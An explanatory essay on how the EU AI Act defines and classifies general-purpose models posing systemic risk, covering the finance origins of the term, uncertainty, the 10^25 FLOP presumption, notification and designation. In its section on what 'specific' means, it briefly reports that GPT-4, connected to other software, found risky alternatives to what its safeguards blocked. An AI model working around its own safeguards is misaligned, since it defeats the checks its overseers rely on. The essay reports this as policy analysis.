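# Systemic risk in AI law: how it is defined, whether it can be measured, and what the law does with uncertainty

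## What do "systemic risk" and "uncertainty" mean?

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, rather than just one of its parts. The term comes from banking, where people worry that one failed bank will bring down others. In 2024 the European Union borrowed it for the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, but used it differently. The Act applies the term to the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that run behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and places extra duties on the companies that develop them. In practice, models are classified mainly by how much computation was used to train them. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros).

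Nobody can say with much confidence how dangerous these models are, so the debate about the law is also a debate about uncertainty, a word that economists, scientists and lawyers each use differently. "Systemic risk" and "uncertainty" are both much older than the AI Act, and part of the current disagreement comes from their older meanings.

### The meaning in finance

The idea of systemic risk goes back to the bank runs of the 1930s. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026), economists developed it in the 1980s and 1990s, and it reached policymakers with the Lamfalussy report of 1990, a study by central bankers of how banks settle payments among themselves.

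In *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?*, Kaufman and Scott (2003) give one of the most quoted definitions of systemic risk, the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". In such a breakdown the parts move together, as when many banks fail within a few months or the prices of most securities drop at once. If a single bank fails because its managers made bad loans, its owners and creditors lose money, but the failure is not systemic.

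The parts of a system can fail together in several ways. A war or a deep recession can hit every bank at the same time, even if no losses spread from one bank to another. Losses can also spread through the debts banks owe each other. Suppose Bank A fails while it owes Bank B 100 million euros, and B recovers only 40 million, losing 60 million. If B's capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before anyone else suffers) is 50 million, B is now insolvent too and cannot pay what it owes Bank C. With capital of 70 million, B would have survived and the losses would not have reached C. These figures are invented to illustrate the mechanism Kaufman and Scott describe.

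A bank run can spread damage without such debts. Suppose A failed because of bad property loans. Depositors at Bank D start to wonder whether D made the same sort of loans. They cannot find out quickly, and if D is in trouble, whoever withdraws last may get nothing, so they take their money out right away. D has lent most of that money out for years ahead. It has to sell its loans in a hurry, at poor prices, and may fail even though it was sound on the morning A failed. Even in finance, then, damage can spread partly through a lack of knowledge, in this case depositors' doubt about D's loans.

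Kaufman and Scott reviewed the American record and found little evidence that failing banks had caused solvent ones to fail. When Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks held deposits with it or had lent it money. The federal deposit insurer protected all of them, so none lost anything. Congressional staff calculated that without this protection, 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost sixty cents on the dollar, and none if they had lost ten. Kaufman and Scott published this five years before the crisis of 2008, and it would be unwise to rely much on their optimism now, but the example still shows what it takes to check a claim of systemic risk. The staff could calculate how far a loss would spread because they had a list of banks, the debts between them and the capital of each.

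EU law has defined systemic risk since the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up the European Systemic Risk Board. The Board, under the president of the European Central Bank, oversees the financial system as a whole and can issue warnings. The regulation defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the real economy and the EU's internal market. It adds that every type of financial firm, market or infrastructure may be systemically important to some extent. It also requires the Board to develop indicators "to identify and measure" the risk, so its drafters evidently thought this was possible.

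*What is systemic risk anyway* (2009), a blog post from the Atlanta Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, called even Kaufman and Scott's definition imprecise and objected that another would include earthquakes, oil price rises and coups. *Where is the 'system' in systemic risk literature*, an automated review of 65 finance articles, found no consensus on how to define, identify or monitor systemic risk. The AI Act's term therefore came from finance without a settled meaning, though people there at least agreed on which system they were worried about.

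### The wider meaning in risk studies

Outside finance, the term has come to cover much more. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises their governments, published *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* in 2003. The report defines a systemic risk as one that "affects the systems on which society depends", such as health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. It covers natural disasters, industrial accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety, but not financial markets.

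They used "risk" in the usual technical sense, as the probability of a harmful event combined with the damage it would do. But they also wrote that some of the new hazards might do extensive, perhaps irreversible harm and came with "extreme uncertainty", which makes their probability hard to estimate. They thought that tighter trade, travel and information networks help rescuers to organise but also give an accident or a disease more routes to spread.

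The definition is broad, but it has no cut-off for how much damage a flood must do to count as systemic, or for how far a society must depend on a system before the system matters in this sense.

The German sociologist Ortwin Renn has done much to develop the idea. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) lists four characteristics of systemic risks: complexity, uncertainty, ambiguity and ripple effects. Mad cow disease, which the OECD report mentions among the risk debates of its day, has all four.

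Complexity means that many causes act together, so nobody can predict the outcome from any one of them. The spread of mad cow disease, for example, depended on cattle feed, slaughterhouse practice and people's diets, and years passed between infection and symptoms. *Conceptualizing social risk in relation to climate change and assisted ecosystem adaptation* defines uncertainty as covering both gaps in knowledge and variation in how systems respond to the same stimulus. When British ministers acknowledged in 1996 that the cattle disease had probably caused a fatal brain disease in humans, no one knew how many people would die of it. Ambiguity means that people can look at the same facts and disagree about what they mean or what to do. They could disagree, for instance, about whether a risk of unknown size to people who ate beef justified slaughtering millions of cattle. Ripple effects are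 the wider consequences, in this case for beef exports, farm incomes and public trust in food officials. *Systemic Risks from Different Perspectives* (Renn, Laubichler and colleagues, 2022) specifies that the harm crosses into systems other than the one where it began.

An official can use this list to see what sort of trouble to expect, but not to decide whether a given risk is systemic. Renn treats uncertainty as part of what makes a risk systemic, whereas in a bank run it helps the damage spread.

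### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight made the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people know the odds, either by reasoning, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. Under uncertainty they do not, because the case is too unlike earlier ones. One of his examples of risk was the champagne maker, who loses a fairly steady share of his bottles to bursting. He cannot predict which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly how many will, so he treats the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory has no such record and must use his judgement. By Knight's definitions, much of what people call systemic risk is uncertainty.

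Risk analysts make a related distinction between chance variation, called aleatory uncertainty, and lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. Rolls of a fair die stay unpredictable however long anyone studies it. If the die may be loaded, we also lack information about its bias, and a thousand throws would supply most of that information. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, a research agenda, recommends that assessors represent both kinds of uncertainty, and warns that the usual probability methods may fail where much is unknown or still changing.

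Under ignorance, people do not even know which outcomes are possible. The chemists who brought chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators around 1930 did not estimate the probability of damage to the ozone layer, because the possibility had not occurred to them.

### Three kinds of uncertainty about one model

For a law on AI, it helps to distinguish three kinds of uncertainty: scientific uncertainty, legal uncertainty and value disagreement. People who argue about the AI Act often shift from one to another, so a hypothetical case may help. A company has just finished training a model that answers virology exam questions better than most graduate students do, but nobody has checked whether it would help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

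Scientific uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about how likely or how severe a harm is. The model's exam marks, for example, don't show whether it would help an amateur succeed in a laboratory. The company could reduce this uncertainty with a trial in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks, half of them with the model and half without. Some chance variation would remain, since a model may refuse a request 99 times and answer it the hundredth time, but testers can estimate that rate by repeating the request many times. Ignorance is harder to deal with, because no trial will reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought to test for.

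Legal uncertainty is the inability to tell in advance whom a rule covers or what it requires. Suppose the company's training run falls just above or just below 10^25 operations, depending on which work the total includes. Its lawyers cannot say whether the extra duties apply and, if they do, may not know how much testing is enough. The trial with volunteers would not help with the first question and would help little with the second. Guidance from the regulator or a court judgment would help.

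Suppose that the trial is over, the lawyers have their answer, and everyone accepts that the model makes a rare disaster slightly more likely but also speeds up vaccine research. One official would still block its release, and another would allow it. This is a value disagreement, a dispute over which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable. Renn's term "ambiguity" mainly refers to such disputes, although it also covers disputes over how to interpret a finding. More data alone will not resolve a value disagreement, so it matters who has the authority to decide.

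Each of these kinds of uncertainty can exist without the others. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is legally clear even if researchers are unsure how many lives it saves. Engineers may know exactly what load a bridge will bear, but if a statute requires only "adequate" strength, the builder may still not know whether the bridge complies. A legislator can therefore reduce one kind of uncertainty without reducing another.

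### The AI Act and its vocabulary

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is essentially a product safety law whose duties increase with the expected harm. Software that screens job applicants faces strict requirements, while a spam filter faces almost none. This approach depends on knowing what the software is for, but a general-purpose model can serve thousands of purposes. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Samuel Carey (2025) recounts how ChatGPT arrived almost two years after the European Commission proposed the law, and how negotiators then added rules for general-purpose models at a late stage, in a separate chapter. All providers of these models have some duties, mostly documentation. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate the models and assess and reduce the risks. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the providers.

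In this vocabulary, a model is the trained mathematical object that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It is general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and developers can build it into many different systems. A system is what people use, a model together with an interface and any other software it needs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains GPT models. The provider of a model is the company or body that develops it and places it on the market. The Act attaches systemic risk to the model, although a model can affect people only once someone has put it into a system.

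The figure of 10^25 refers to the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that computers carry out during training. Carey's article mistakenly treats it as a rate per second. The two are easy to confuse because engineers also write FLOPS for operations per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, while ten thousand such chips would need less than twelve days.

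In the Act, systemic risk is, roughly, a large-scale risk that is specific to the most advanced models and can spread along the chain of businesses building on them. Risk in finance also spreads, through the links between banks, but Carey points out that many of the dangers of AI arise from how a model interacts with the society around it. Hacker and colleagues object that defining systemic risk by the capabilities of single models conflicts with decades of research on how the parts of a system interact.

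This leaves two readings of "systemic risk" in the AI Act. On the first, it is a measurable threshold. A provider adds up the operations used in training and compares the total with 10^25. The count is a rough proxy for what the model can do, and the Commission can change the threshold when it no longer reflects capability well. On the second, the term is a label for what is not known. Carey holds this view, and Hacker and colleagues cite other scholars who see the label more as a precaution under uncertainty than as an identified threat to the stability of any system. Both sides accept that the number measures computation, but they disagree about whether it also measures risk or only marks the models about which people know too little.

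## How does the EU AI Act define systemic risk?

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions that a risk must meet to be systemic. In the European Commission's copy of *Article 3*, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", have "a significant impact on the Union market", and be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

The impact on the market may come from the models' reach, meaning roughly how many people and businesses use them, or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. The value chain runs from the company that trains a model, through the firms that build products on it, to the people who use those products. If a model tends to write insecure code, for example, every programming assistant built on it may do the same, and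 the flaw may end up in banking and hospital software.

The final text joins reach and negative effects with "or", so either is enough for a risk to qualify as systemic. The December 2023 version, which Kutterer (2024) analysed in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, required both. Read literally, the final text could cover a risk because the models are very widely used, even if nobody has pointed to a particular harm, although it would be odd to call something a risk if nobody could say what harm it might do.

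### A standard that moves with the frontier

Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most ...". This definition compares a model with other models rather than with a fixed standard, and despite the name, it does not mention impact.

The standard therefore rises whenever someone releases a better model. GPT-4 was among the most advanced models when negotiators agreed on these rules in December 2023. A new model with the same abilities would be far from the frontier in 2026, and would not have high-impact capabilities. Other companies' progress could also remove GPT-4 itself from the class, even if it had as many users as before and gave them the same bad answers. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". They add that when progress stalls and many models perform about equally well, it becomes unclear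 which ones count as the most advanced. The fixed compute threshold partly hides this problem in practice, because the amount of compute used to train a model never falls, but the threshold only supports a presumption and does not change the definition.

A relative standard has some merit when the concern is harms that nobody has discovered yet. *Recital 111*, one of the introductory paragraphs in which EU legislators explain a law, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is in use. It therefore makes sense to watch the newest models most closely and relax as experience builds up. But relaxing is justified only for harms that experience has ruled out. If a model has been causing a known harm for three years, the release of a better model doesn't make that harm less worrying.

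### How the term entered the bill

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no systemic-risk category. According to Kutterer, companies that supplied pre-trained models were expected only to cooperate with the firms that built systems on them. The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, at first wanted to exclude general-purpose AI. In 2022 they wanted to apply some of the rules for high-risk systems to it, and they settled their position that December, days after ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament settled its position in June 2023 and went further. Its text would have required every developer of a "foundation model", the usual term at the time, to look for and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

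Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models only. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, France and Germany were among the governments that opposed this tiered approach. Google (2023) also objected, telling negotiators that a model's size or popularity "does not predict its level of risk". The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that Germany, France and Italy pressed for self-regulation through a code of conduct, and that the Commission responded with a weaker text that kept the tiers. In a compromise from the Council of the EU (2023), the upper tier had become "GPAI models with systemic risks" (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Negotiators planned to identify these models at first by training compute and number of business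 users.

The negotiators seem to have decided to have an upper tier before they had worked out how to define the risk that would justify it. That may explain why lawyers find the definition circular. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* calls it "somewhat tautological", and Kutterer makes the same complaint. The Act defines systemic risks as those specific to high-impact capabilities, and it defines those capabilities as whatever the most advanced models can do. The complaint is slightly unfair, because Article 3(65) also lists harms to health, safety and rights. But the list is so broad that the main limit on the definition is the word "specific".

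### What "specific" might mean

If a risk is "specific" only when weaker models do not pose it at all, few of the risks in OpenAI's March 2023 safety report on GPT-4 would qualify. The report listed risks including false statements, bias, disinformation, weapons, loss of privacy and cyberattacks, and Kutterer noted that smaller predecessors had already shown most of them. The newly observed risk came from connecting GPT-4 to other software, which allowed it to find risky alternatives to things that its safeguards blocked.

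Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings of the definition. The strictest requires a whole category of risk, such as cyberattacks or bioterrorism, to be unique to the most advanced models. A more moderate reading allows weaker models to pose the same kind of risk, but the level of risk has to be significantly higher in the most advanced ones. The loosest requires only that the risk come from some capability that the most advanced models have, such as writing text or generating images, even if hundreds of other models have it too.

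They would prefer something close to the loosest reading but conclude that the moderate one prevails. Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk by probability and severity, both of which come in degrees. Recital 110 likewise describes systemic risks as increasing with model capabilities, which would make little sense if a risk were either unique to the frontier or absent. Against the loosest reading, they point out that regulators must identify high-impact capabilities by benchmarks (standard tests of performance) and training compute, neither of which would be needed to establish that a model can write text. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice also rest on the assumption that "high-impact capabilities" refers to more advanced abilities.

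On the moderate reading, whether a risk is specific depends on how much the most advanced models increase it, however large it was before. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain kind of attack would cause 10 billion euros of damage. With the best older model its yearly probability is 1 in 1,000, and a new model raises this to 1 in 100. The expected damage rises from 10 million to 100 million euros a year, so the risk is specific to the new model. Now suppose that another kind of attack is just as damaging but has a yearly probability of 1 in 100 with either model. The expected damage is again 100 million euros a year, but the new model adds nothing to it, so this risk is not specific and therefore not systemic.

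Hallucination, in which a model confidently states a falsehood, looks like the opposite of a frontier risk because better models tend to do it less. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found hallucination rates of 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29 per cent for the more advanced GPT-4. They see only a "narrow road" to including hallucination, based on the argument that people may be more inclined to act on a falsehood when a better model has phrased it persuasively and backed it with plausible sources.

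*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that a model can pose systemic risk through wide use alone, even if it is not at the frontier. A slight political slant in a chatbot hardly matters if a thousand people use it, but it could shift public opinion if a hundred million do, even if the chatbot is not especially capable. The study relies partly on recital 111, which treats a model as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".

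However, the same sentence of the recital begins by stating that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", so it supports both sides. Negotiators spent January 2024 aligning the recitals with the articles, according to a later note from the Council of the EU, but they did not fully succeed on this point. Recitals can help a court interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, and Article 3(65) mentions reach only after tying the risk to high-impact capabilities. The wording therefore better supports Hacker and colleagues' argument.

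### What counts as an impact on the Union market

A narrow reading of "Union market" would cover only economic and commercial effects, so a violation of someone's rights would count only if it disturbed trade, employment or investment. The Act's origins give this reading some support. The EU based the law largely on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national rules for the sake of the single market, and modelled the Act on product safety law.

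Hacker and colleagues argue for a broader reading, in which the market includes the legal order that governs it. Employers and shops in the EU have to follow rules against discrimination, for instance, so on this reading an attack on those rules is an attack on the market. The Act's stated aims include protecting fundamental rights, and Article 3(65) mentions effects on those rights as a way market impact can arise. Hacker and colleagues concede that this does not settle the matter, because someone still has to show both a violation and an impact on the market. They would like the Commission to clarify the point in guidelines and legislators eventually to drop the market condition.

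### Three cases

Suppose that a new model gives an amateur much better help towards a biological weapon than any earlier model did. If the definition requires a new category of risk, this case does not qualify, because older models could offer some help too. The legislators can hardly have wanted this, since the recitals mention lower barriers to weapons development as a concern. If the definition requires a significantly higher level of risk, the case qualifies, but someone has to measure the difference. The hypothetical trial described earlier, in which some volunteers used a model and others did not, would need a third group working with an older model. The case meets the other conditions more clearly. An epidemic would close factories and shops, so it would affect the market even in the narrow sense, and the same dangerous help could turn up in any product built on the model.

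Fake nude images are harder to fit into the definition. Hacker and colleagues cite several studies of "nudification", in which people use image models well behind the frontier to undress women in photographs. The harm to the victims is severe and already happening. But because weaker models do this well enough, frontier models may not significantly increase the risk, in which case it is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Under the loosest reading, the risk might still count as systemic because advanced models can also generate images, but the provider of an older model would escape the extra duties because that model lacks high-impact capabilities. A model that only makes images may not be general-purpose either, since Article 3(63) requires competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". The narrow reading of the market is a further obstacle, because humiliation has no obvious monetary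 value.

A leading company's product can also produce the same images, as Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, did at scale on the social network X. Even so, the moderate reading would require evidence that Grok's more advanced capabilities made the problem significantly worse.

In the third case, hundreds of companies use the same model to sort job applications, and it marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced employer can try elsewhere, but if every employer relies on the same model, they may all reject the applicant for the same reason. Of the three cases, this one is closest to the older meaning of systemic risk, in which the parts of a system fail together.

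It is less clear whether discrimination is a risk specific to advanced models. Hacker and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Training larger models on feedback can reduce some open prejudice, but implicit bias, which appears in a model's associations even when it avoids prejudiced statements, seems to grow with size in the GPT and Llama families. They conclude that discrimination qualifies, partly because companies use advanced models more widely and people trust them more. Those reasons would apply equally to a popular model of middling ability. Their case that discrimination affects the market is stronger, because biased hiring keeps people out of jobs they would do well, which is clearly an economic loss.

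Job applicants still have some protection, because the European Commission counts recruitment software among the Act's high-risk systems. But the requirements for high-risk systems apply to each system separately, and a company checking its own software may not notice that hundreds of other companies are rejecting the same people.

### Probability, severity and fundamental rights

Article 3(2) defines risk as the "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. This usual technical definition comes from engineering, where it works well for problems such as a faulty brake. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) examines whether it also works for fundamental rights such as privacy, free expression and a fair trial. The paper mainly covers the Act's rules for AI systems, but the same definition applies to models.

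The probability of harm depends on how the event is defined. If one conversation in a million does serious harm, the probability of harm in any given conversation is tiny, but a service that handles ten million conversations a day will cause about ten such harms daily. For events that have never happened, the estimate also depends on the statistical method. Some statisticians would put the probability at zero until one occurs, while others would start from a prior estimate above zero and revise it as evidence comes in. A provider allowed to choose the first method has a reason to collect less data.

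Severity is even harder to measure, because rights have no common unit. The Commission said in 2021 that it could not express the Act's impact on fundamental rights in money. Courts sometimes have to put a sum on a violation. One EU court ordered the Commission to pay 400 euros to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent abroad. But few people would say this sum measures how much privacy matters, and it is hard to imagine an equivalent for democracy. Gasiola and colleagues think that people can rank violations by seriousness without putting a price on them.

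There remains the word "combination". The obvious method is to multiply the probability of each possible event by its severity and add up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of an event E and s(E) is its severity. Suppose one harm has a severity of 1,000,000 on some scale and a probability of one in a million, while another has a severity of 10 and a probability of one half. Multiplying severity by probability gives expected risks of 1 and 5, so the less severe harm ranks higher. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act does not rank risks this way. It bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, because of how seriously this interferes with people's rights, regardless of how likely the harm is. They infer that regulators should consider severity before probability, and should also weigh a system's purpose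 and the costs of regulating it. They conclude that the definition can fit fundamental rights, but only if nobody treats it as simple multiplication.

The choice of method could decide which systemic risks rank highest. Röttger and colleagues observe that experts disagree about how likely frontier models are to cause catastrophic harm, while harms from wide use, such as bias, are less severe but almost certainly already occurring. Considering severity first favours attention to weapons. Multiplying severity by probability could favour either kind of harm, depending on how one estimates the unknown probability of catastrophe.

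Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever method gives them the lightest duties. Theodoros Karathanasis, a legal researcher, has a similar worry about the wording of Article 3(65). *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI*, the Chair AI Regulation's summary of his 2025 paper, reports that he considers terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" unclear and repetitive. He also finds that the definition allows two interpretations, which raise different problems about where the risk comes from and how far it affects the market. A provider might then admit that a risk is significant but deny that it is systemic, or argue that it fits none of the categories in the Code of Practice. This is a prediction, and the ambiguity could also disadvantage providers if the Commission interprets the definition broadly.

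### Separating the risk from the models covered

Hacker and colleagues trace much of the trouble to the Act's use of one definition for two purposes. It is supposed to explain what makes a risk systemic, and also to limit the extra duties to a small number of models. They would separate these. Whether a risk is systemic would depend on four criteria:

- how large and widespread the expected damage is
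- whether there is collective harm beyond the sum of the harms to individuals
- whether the damage may be irreversible
- whether complex connections allow it to spread in ways that are hard to predict or contain

None of these mentions how advanced a model is. ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. This was a serious wrong to him, but it is not a systemic harm as long as such cases remain exceptional. If models produced so many plausible falsehoods that people stopped trusting court evidence or news, the harm would be systemic, and correcting each falsehood would not undo it.

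A separate rule would then determine which providers have extra duties, and it could use training compute, test results, release date or company size. Legislators could openly defend this rule as a way to spare small firms, draw a clear line or focus enforcement where it matters most, without implying that all other models are harmless. An older image model could pose a systemic risk and still fall outside the rule, and people could then debate whether the rule should cover it. A competitor's release of a better model would also no longer be enough to end an existing model's systemic risk.

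The criteria have no cut-offs, though, which was also a weakness of the OECD's definition. Hacker and colleagues apply them to large-scale discrimination, hallucination and the environmental damage caused by AI, and find that all three qualify. If the criteria exclude so little, nearly all the limits would have to come from the rule on coverage, and people would still argue about which harms deserve priority when applying it. A marked-up copy of *Article 3* shows that the EU's July 2026 amendments added definitions for smaller companies but did not change those of risk, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk.

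## How is a model classified as posing systemic risk?

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the Act, only a general-purpose model can be classified as posing systemic risk. It is classified this way if it has high-impact capabilities, in which case its provider must notify the Commission, or if the Commission designates it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test for this first step. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose that figure because it is about how much computation developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It is a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. An earlier draft proposed 10^22, according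 to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure because its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits.

The test is only indicative, and whether a model is general-purpose ultimately depends on the range of tasks it can perform. A chess program trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose, so presumably one trained with 10^26 could not pose systemic risk in the Act's sense either. Image models are more likely to qualify than the wording of Article 3(63) suggests, because the Commission thinks the variety of pictures they produce may be enough.

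The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The European Commission's publication page dates them 18 July 2025. A legal update on Mondaq, which carries law firms' notes, gives 18 July 2026. The year is probably a typo, as there is no sign of a second edition.

### Capabilities and the presumption

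Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as assessed with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. The article doesn't specify which benchmarks to use or what score counts, so a provider has to judge for itself whether its model matches the most advanced models in the world.

The presumption makes classification easier, because nobody has to test a model first if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Below that figure, there is no presumption either way. A company whose model matched the most advanced ones with half the compute would still have to notify the Commission, although outsiders would find it harder to notice if it didn't. Carey objects that the threshold rests on a false assumption that models below it cannot pose systemic risk. This overstates what the law says,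 because the capability test and the Commission's power to designate models both apply below the threshold. In practice, though, models below it may still end up being treated as if they posed no systemic risk.

The Commission must change the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art, for example because better algorithms achieve more with the same compute. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. These time limits appear in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 law that amended the Act.

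### Counting the operations

The total includes the computation used in the long first run, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Under Recital 111, it also includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model, which is later and usually shorter training that adjusts its behaviour. Running the finished model for customers does not count.

The guidelines describe two ways of estimating the total. The first starts from the hardware:

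Compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which is about 2.6 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second but averages 40 per cent of that, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. The run takes about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

The second method starts from the model's design. For the usual kind of language model, the approximation is:

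Compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that each parameter takes part in for each token during training. About two (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works out how to correct the error.

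Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and its training data came to about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is almost four times the threshold, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

The guidelines accept an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 per cent. This margin makes no difference for Llama, since 30 per cent less would still be about 2.7 × 10^25. But a provider whose best estimate is 9 × 10^24 may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, and so have exceeded the threshold without knowing it. This part of the law therefore leaves some uncertainty in a fairly narrow band near the threshold, but is clear for models well above or below it.

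### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's copy of *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second part matters because companies plan large training runs well in advance. A run that uses 3 × 10^25 operations at a steady pace over 90 days crosses the threshold on day 30, but the company already knew that it would when it reserved the chips, so the two weeks may end before training begins.

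With its notification, the provider can argue that the model should not be in the class. It must show that the model's "specific characteristics" mean it "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks, despite its high-impact capabilities. If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the class. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

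Article 51 and the rebuttal clause are probably best read together as classifying a model with high-impact capabilities as posing systemic risk unless its provider proves that the risk is absent. Article 51 by itself seems to make such capabilities sufficient. But the rebuttal clause would be pointless if every model with them posed systemic risk, so the legislators must have thought that some do not.

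A provider could try to do this by disputing one of the other conditions in Article 3(65). For example, a company that supplies a frontier model to a single research institute, on computers with no outside connection, could argue that no risk can spread along a value chain with one customer. The Commission might reply that someone could steal the model and publish it.

A company might also argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, for example because it used 2 × 10^25 operations on an experiment that failed. Strictly, this argument doesn't fit the rebuttal clause, which is for models that do have such capabilities. The company would instead be disputing the presumption that its model has them. The Commission presumably has to consider the argument anyway, because otherwise the presumption would be a fixed rule. The argument should also get easier to make as a model ages. Meta could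 say that Llama 3.1 405B no longer matches the most advanced models, however much computation its training took.

When the science is unsettled, a model's classification can depend on who has the burden of proof. In the earlier example of the virology model, suppose no one has yet run the trial with volunteers. If the Commission had to prove that the model was dangerous, the extra duties would not apply. But the provider has to prove that it isn't, so the model stays in the class and the provider must meet those duties, even though the scientific question is still open.

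### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. For this it has to find that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in the capability test, taking account of the criteria in Annex XIII. There are seven:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data, measured for example in tokens
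- the training compute, or signs of it such as the cost, duration and energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how readily it learns new tasks and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
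- the number of registered end-users

The annex gives no figure for end-users, although Carey's article mentions one million. Reaching 10,000 business users satisfies only one of the seven criteria, so it does not automatically classify a model as posing systemic risk.

Carey points out that the annex gives no weights and does not make clear whether all the criteria must count in each case. Recital 111 provides only for an "overall assessment". Suppose that one model has 50,000 business users and middling test results, while another has 200 users and excels at designing proteins. The Commission could use the annex to justify designating either, both or neither, so a provider would struggle to predict the outcome. An exact formula would be more predictable, but companies could then design their models to score just below the threshold.

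The words "or an impact" suggest that the Commission could designate a model of ordinary ability because it is very popular, which raises the dispute over reach again. But the capability test they refer to contains no standard of impact, so it is hard to say what an equivalent impact would be. The provider could also contest the designation by relying on the wording of Article 3(65), and a court would have to decide.

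A provider that has "objective, detailed and new reasons" can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 mentions reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated, not for those classified through the compute presumption, although these can fall behind the frontier just as easily. The Commission must also publish a list of models classified as posing systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

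### When a modified model counts as new

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that only those who make significant modifications take on a provider's duties. Under the full guidelines, which the page summarises, a company normally becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

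Further training by the original provider does not normally create a new model. The guidelines treat it as part of the same model's lifecycle, which begins with the first large training run.

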